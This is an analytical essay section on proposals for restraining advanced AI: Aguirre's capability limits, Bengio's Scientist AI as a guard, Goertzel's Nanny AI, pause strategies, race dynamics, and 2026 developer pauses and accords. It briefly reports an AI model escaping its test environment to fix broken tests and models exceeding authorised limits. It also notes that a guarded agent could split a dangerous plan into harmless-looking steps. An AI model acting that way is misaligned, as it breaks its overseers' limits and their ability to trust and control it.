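Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes AGI as a combination of autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (the range of tasks a system can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. A program that bids in auctions by itself is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, is highly intelligent but not general. Aguirre would stop companies from combining all three properties at or above the level of the best humans, because he thinks the combination would let machines replace people instead of helping them. He would still let companies build systems with two of the properties, under careful regulation.

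Governments would enforce this partly by limiting how much computation anyone could use to train or run an AI. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so inspectors could track the chips, and manufacturers could build limits into them. A developer who combined the three properties would be strictly liable, and so would have to pay for any harm even if nobody had been careless.

Medicine could still advance quickly without such an agent. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, is a narrow tool. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, argues that tools could provide "(almost) everything humanity wants", because the world already has plenty of talented scientists who would use them. But tools probably couldn't match Amodei's estimate of a century of medical progress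 in a decade, which depends on millions of AIs doing a biologist's whole job. Aguirre's limits would leave much of that job to people. The chapter admits that curing every disease would take longer, and calls this a real drawback.

It also says that if people wait until superintelligence is safe, almost everyone will still get the rewards. That is too optimistic about people alive today, because about 22% of them would die during a ten-year delay at the death rate Bostrom uses, though better medicine could lower that share.

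Good tools also make the gamble on superintelligence less attractive. Anna's limit was a 60% risk because she was comparing 100 years of life with 40. If tools alone would give her 60 years, her limit falls to 40%.

Tools would bring dangers of their own. A murderer who wants a new chemical weapon now has to find a team of chemists willing to break the law, and a capable AI could take their place. Keep The Future Human also predicts fraud, manipulation and lost jobs. Its answer to whether people could manage such tools is "a clear...maybe". It proposes that developers state the probability that a system will exceed its limits and justify the number, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. Engineers can already prove a few simple properties of short programs, such as whether a person can switch them off, but nobody can yet do this for a large AI.

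The boundary is also hard to draw. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of AI researchers said that AGI already exists. If they are right, Aguirre's rule would require companies to withdraw products that people already use, which is much harder than stopping a product before release.

### An AI that explains but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, is the lead author of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability.

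Suppose doctors ask whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver. The system finds two theories of how the drug works. One is 70% likely to be true and implies a 1% chance of damage, and the other is 30% likely and implies a 20% chance. The system weights each chance by the theory's probability and estimates the risk at 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%. If it had used only the more likely theory, its estimate would have been 1%, which would have given the doctors false confidence.

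The designers would train this system to estimate probabilities accurately, not to please people or bring about any outcome. Its predictions could still affect what happens. If it publicly predicted that a candidate would probably win an election, some voters who oppose her might stay at home. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it what would happen in an imaginary world where the AI did not exist or had no influence. Its answer could not then make the prediction come true.

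Such a system could speed up research in medicine and other sciences. It could propose the experiment that would best distinguish between two theories, though people or other machines would have to carry it out. It could not run a company or care for a frail patient by itself. If other companies built agents anyway, it could also estimate the harm each of an agent's proposed actions might do and block the dangerous ones.

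The guard would need an extremely strict risk limit. Suppose it allows any action with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and an agent takes a million actions a day. If every action came just under the limit and the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 31%. Most actions would be far safer, but an agent could spread a dangerous plan over many steps that each looked harmless.

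Bengio and colleagues claim that more computing power would make a Scientist AI safer, because the training has only one correct solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. That would be a great advantage over agents, which they expect to become more dangerous as they become more capable. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite computing power, and any real system would be an approximation. Their paper is a research plan, so it cannot show that the approximation would be good enough.

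They also explain how someone could turn the system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, following its answer, reporting the result and asking again. A short program could take over the person's part. Preventing this would require security around the system and laws about its use, because the AI's lack of goals would not stop it.

### A nanny for two hundred years

A machine might also enforce the delay. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagines one that watches the world through surveillance systems, commands a huge force of robots and stops anyone from developing technology that would interfere with its work. It would also help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Its programming would strongly discourage it from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat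 arbitrary, it would hand control to a more intelligent AI. People would have used the time to learn how to build a good one. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also mentions a version that would hold superintelligence back forever.

Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He adds that a Nanny AI would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon disagree because, according to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, they think making a Nanny AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a superintelligence safe.

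Goertzel is right that a machine's goals are easier to keep fixed if it does not repeatedly redesign itself. But its makers would still have to give it the right goals at the start. He assumed they could write those goals explicitly, and conceded that giving it the right goals might be harder if they understood its workings poorly. That concession applies to today's AI, which learns its goals through training.

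His nanny is also less limited than it sounds, since he says it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. That probably makes it a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, so it could deliver nearly all the promised benefits, but it would also bring back nearly all the danger, including the loss of freedom that worries Sparrow. The machine would avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people opposed, but people could not enforce this. An off switch might even count as a technology that interfered with its work.

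Goertzel says he hates bosses, and compares the nanny to government, which he dislikes but thinks people need. But citizens can at least change a government. He also accepts that either one group would have to impose a nanny on everyone or the great powers would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. If they could cooperate that closely, they might be able to agree on a ban and enforce it themselves.

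### Do tools turn into agents?

Aguirre's and Bengio's proposals both require AI systems to remain under close human direction, which slows the work. If a task takes 10,000 steps and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals alone would take more than 83 hours. A company that let its AI act without approval could finish long before competitors that required it.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can act for themselves and learn how to learn. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AIs tend to behave more like agents as companies train them to be more effective, even if nobody wants this. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests.

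A tool's advice might also lead its owner to give it more freedom. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, and probably the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. Despite the title, the tool doesn't have to want to become an agent for this to happen, because its owner only has to follow good advice.

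Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a similar pressure on whole economies. As narrow AI takes over routine work, the remaining jobs are those that need flexibility, so a general AI becomes more profitable.

Companies' behavior in 2026 largely supports the objection. In August, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, even though the share reporting any effect on their earnings had stayed at 37%. The scientific results are stronger evidence, because OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem and Anthropic's search for enzymes both relied on large groups of agents. Scientists with good tools might have achieved the same results, but both companies chose to use agents.

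The evidence is about what companies choose when no law constrains them, so it doesn't show that laws would fail. Leaded petrol was useful too, and countries eventually stopped selling it for cars. But drivers had a good substitute. People can also turn an AI tool into an agent by adding a few lines of code, so rules about how they use the tool would be hard to enforce without Aguirre's limits on the chips. Those limits would need regular tightening. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result each year, a system that needs 32 times the limit today would fall within it after five years.

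### How a pause could backfire

People could also pause the development of the most advanced AI while researchers work on safety or voters decide what they want. Bostrom generally favours at least a short pause once AGI exists, but he lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm.

Restricting AI development might shift the work to less careful companies or less cooperative countries, perhaps in secret. If a government stopped civilian projects but exempted national security, the military might get the most advanced AI, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses.

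Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the ban, so that AI advanced in one sudden leap when it ended. People would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first. In the worst case, an ordinary home computer would eventually be able to run a dangerous AI, and no government could control it.

Other harms are political. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when it mattered. If campaigners failed to get a pause and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to them. A bitter campaign could turn AI companies against safety researchers, and a badly written law could take up those researchers' time with paperwork.

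A pause might also last too long, prolonging other dangers that better AI could have reduced. A recession caused by the pause could make people more hostile to one another. Other risks of a pause include a permanent ban and an oppressive enforcement agency.

These worries are all reasonable, but they do not add up to a single case against pausing, because a pause cannot be both so loose that everyone evades it and so strict that nobody can ever restart. Stricter enforcement makes evasion less likely but a permanent halt more likely. Limits on chips would also reduce the build-up of computing power, though they would not stop algorithms from improving. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the 14 harms, and he admits that a campaign could do some good even if it failed, for example by attracting money for safety research. His list is most useful as advice on how to design a pause.

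### Who would have to stop?

A pause by one company, one government or many countries would have different strengths and weaknesses:

| | The leader uses up its lead | National moratorium | International ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | One company | One government | Every country able to build the AI |
| How long it could last | Until a rival catches up | Until foreign rivals catch up, or longer | Indefinitely |
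| Main weakness | It may be too short to help | The work may move abroad or to the army | It may become permanent or oppressive |

Bostrom finds the first option relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. A company that is a year ahead could spend most of that year on safety and still finish first. By November, though, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were about level, so neither company had an obvious lead over the other to spend on safety.

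A government could make all the companies in its country stop at the same time, so none would fall behind a domestic rival. Bostrom thinks officials who impose a pause for practical reasons will probably find it easier to lift than politicians who owe their election to a movement against AI. A government could instead allow development once a system met certain safety standards. This would be better in theory, but he doubts that anyone could write precise enough standards.

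Only an international agreement could stop the work everywhere, and it would need inspections that countries now tend to resist. Bostrom suggests a smaller version, in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. This seems the most promising compromise because neither country would fall behind the other, and a fixed end date would make a permanent ban less likely. However, smaller experiments could continue in secret, and a few months might not be enough to make a superintelligence safe.

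### "Someone less careful will build it anyway"

Developers often defend their work by saying that if they stopped, somebody worse would take their place. In 2011, Goertzel made the same prediction about countries, writing that if the United States gave up AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example to follow.

Sometimes this is a good reason to take part. Suppose a careful company would launch a superintelligence with a 5% risk of catastrophe, and its careless rival would launch one with a 20% risk. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the average risk is 12.5%. Joining therefore lowers the risk, unless the extra competition makes both companies hurry enough to add more than 7.5 percentage points to the risk of each launch.

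The argument for joining is weaker if refusing could help stop everyone from launching. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the careful company's refusal leads to an agreement under which nobody launches. The risk if it stays out is then 0.7 × 20% = 14%, and joining helps only if competition adds less than 1.5 percentage points of risk. The company may also be wrong about how careful it is, since every company can believe it is the most careful and at most one can be right. So it should take part only if it really is more careful, has a fair chance of winning, does little to speed up the race, and could not do more good by refusing.

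The argument, even if sound, shows only that a careful developer is better than a careless one if somebody is going to build a superintelligence, not that building one is good. Carlsmith, for example, works for Anthropic but would rather nobody built one yet. Someone who takes part only because others will should welcome a law that stops everyone, while someone who thinks the benefits justify the danger may oppose it. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. That is some evidence that it would accept limits, though national rules would not bind its rivals abroad and might not slow anyone down.

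Countries might also find it easier to stop than the argument implies. Keep The Future Human says that a country feels unable to stop alone as long as it expects the race to have a winner. If whoever built the first superintelligence would rule the world, each country would want to continue even if its rival stopped. But if even the winner would lose control of the machine, a country would gain nothing by continuing after its rival had stopped. Keep The Future Human calls this a suicide race and compares it to the later Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders came to see that even an unanswered nuclear attack could ruin the attacker, and then agreed to reduce their weapons.

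This would work only if leaders believed the danger was real. A president who thinks there is a 95% chance of controlling a superintelligence may still want to build one first. Inspection would also be harder than it was for nuclear weapons, because inspectors could count missiles, but a country could hide a better algorithm on a memory stick.

### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop some of its work. In August it announced it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. After another incident in September, it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October,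 because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

These decisions delayed valuable work, so they were more than publicity. But OpenAI acted after its own agents had misbehaved, which does not show that a company would stop because of a danger it had only predicted. With a superintelligence, there might be no chance to respond after the first serious incident. The slowdown was also short. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared in November.

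In February, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This change follows the logic of the race argument and means the promise would apply least when competition was closest.

Amodei asked for more restraint in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators could warn the public about a dangerous system, but they would not slow its development unless somebody acted on their findings. They would also need to be free to publish those findings,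 which METR was only partly able to do after assessing Anthropic in October.

In the White House accord of 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its reported terms set no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. Auditors could become useful if governments later agreed on such a limit, because each company would want proof that the others were keeping to it.
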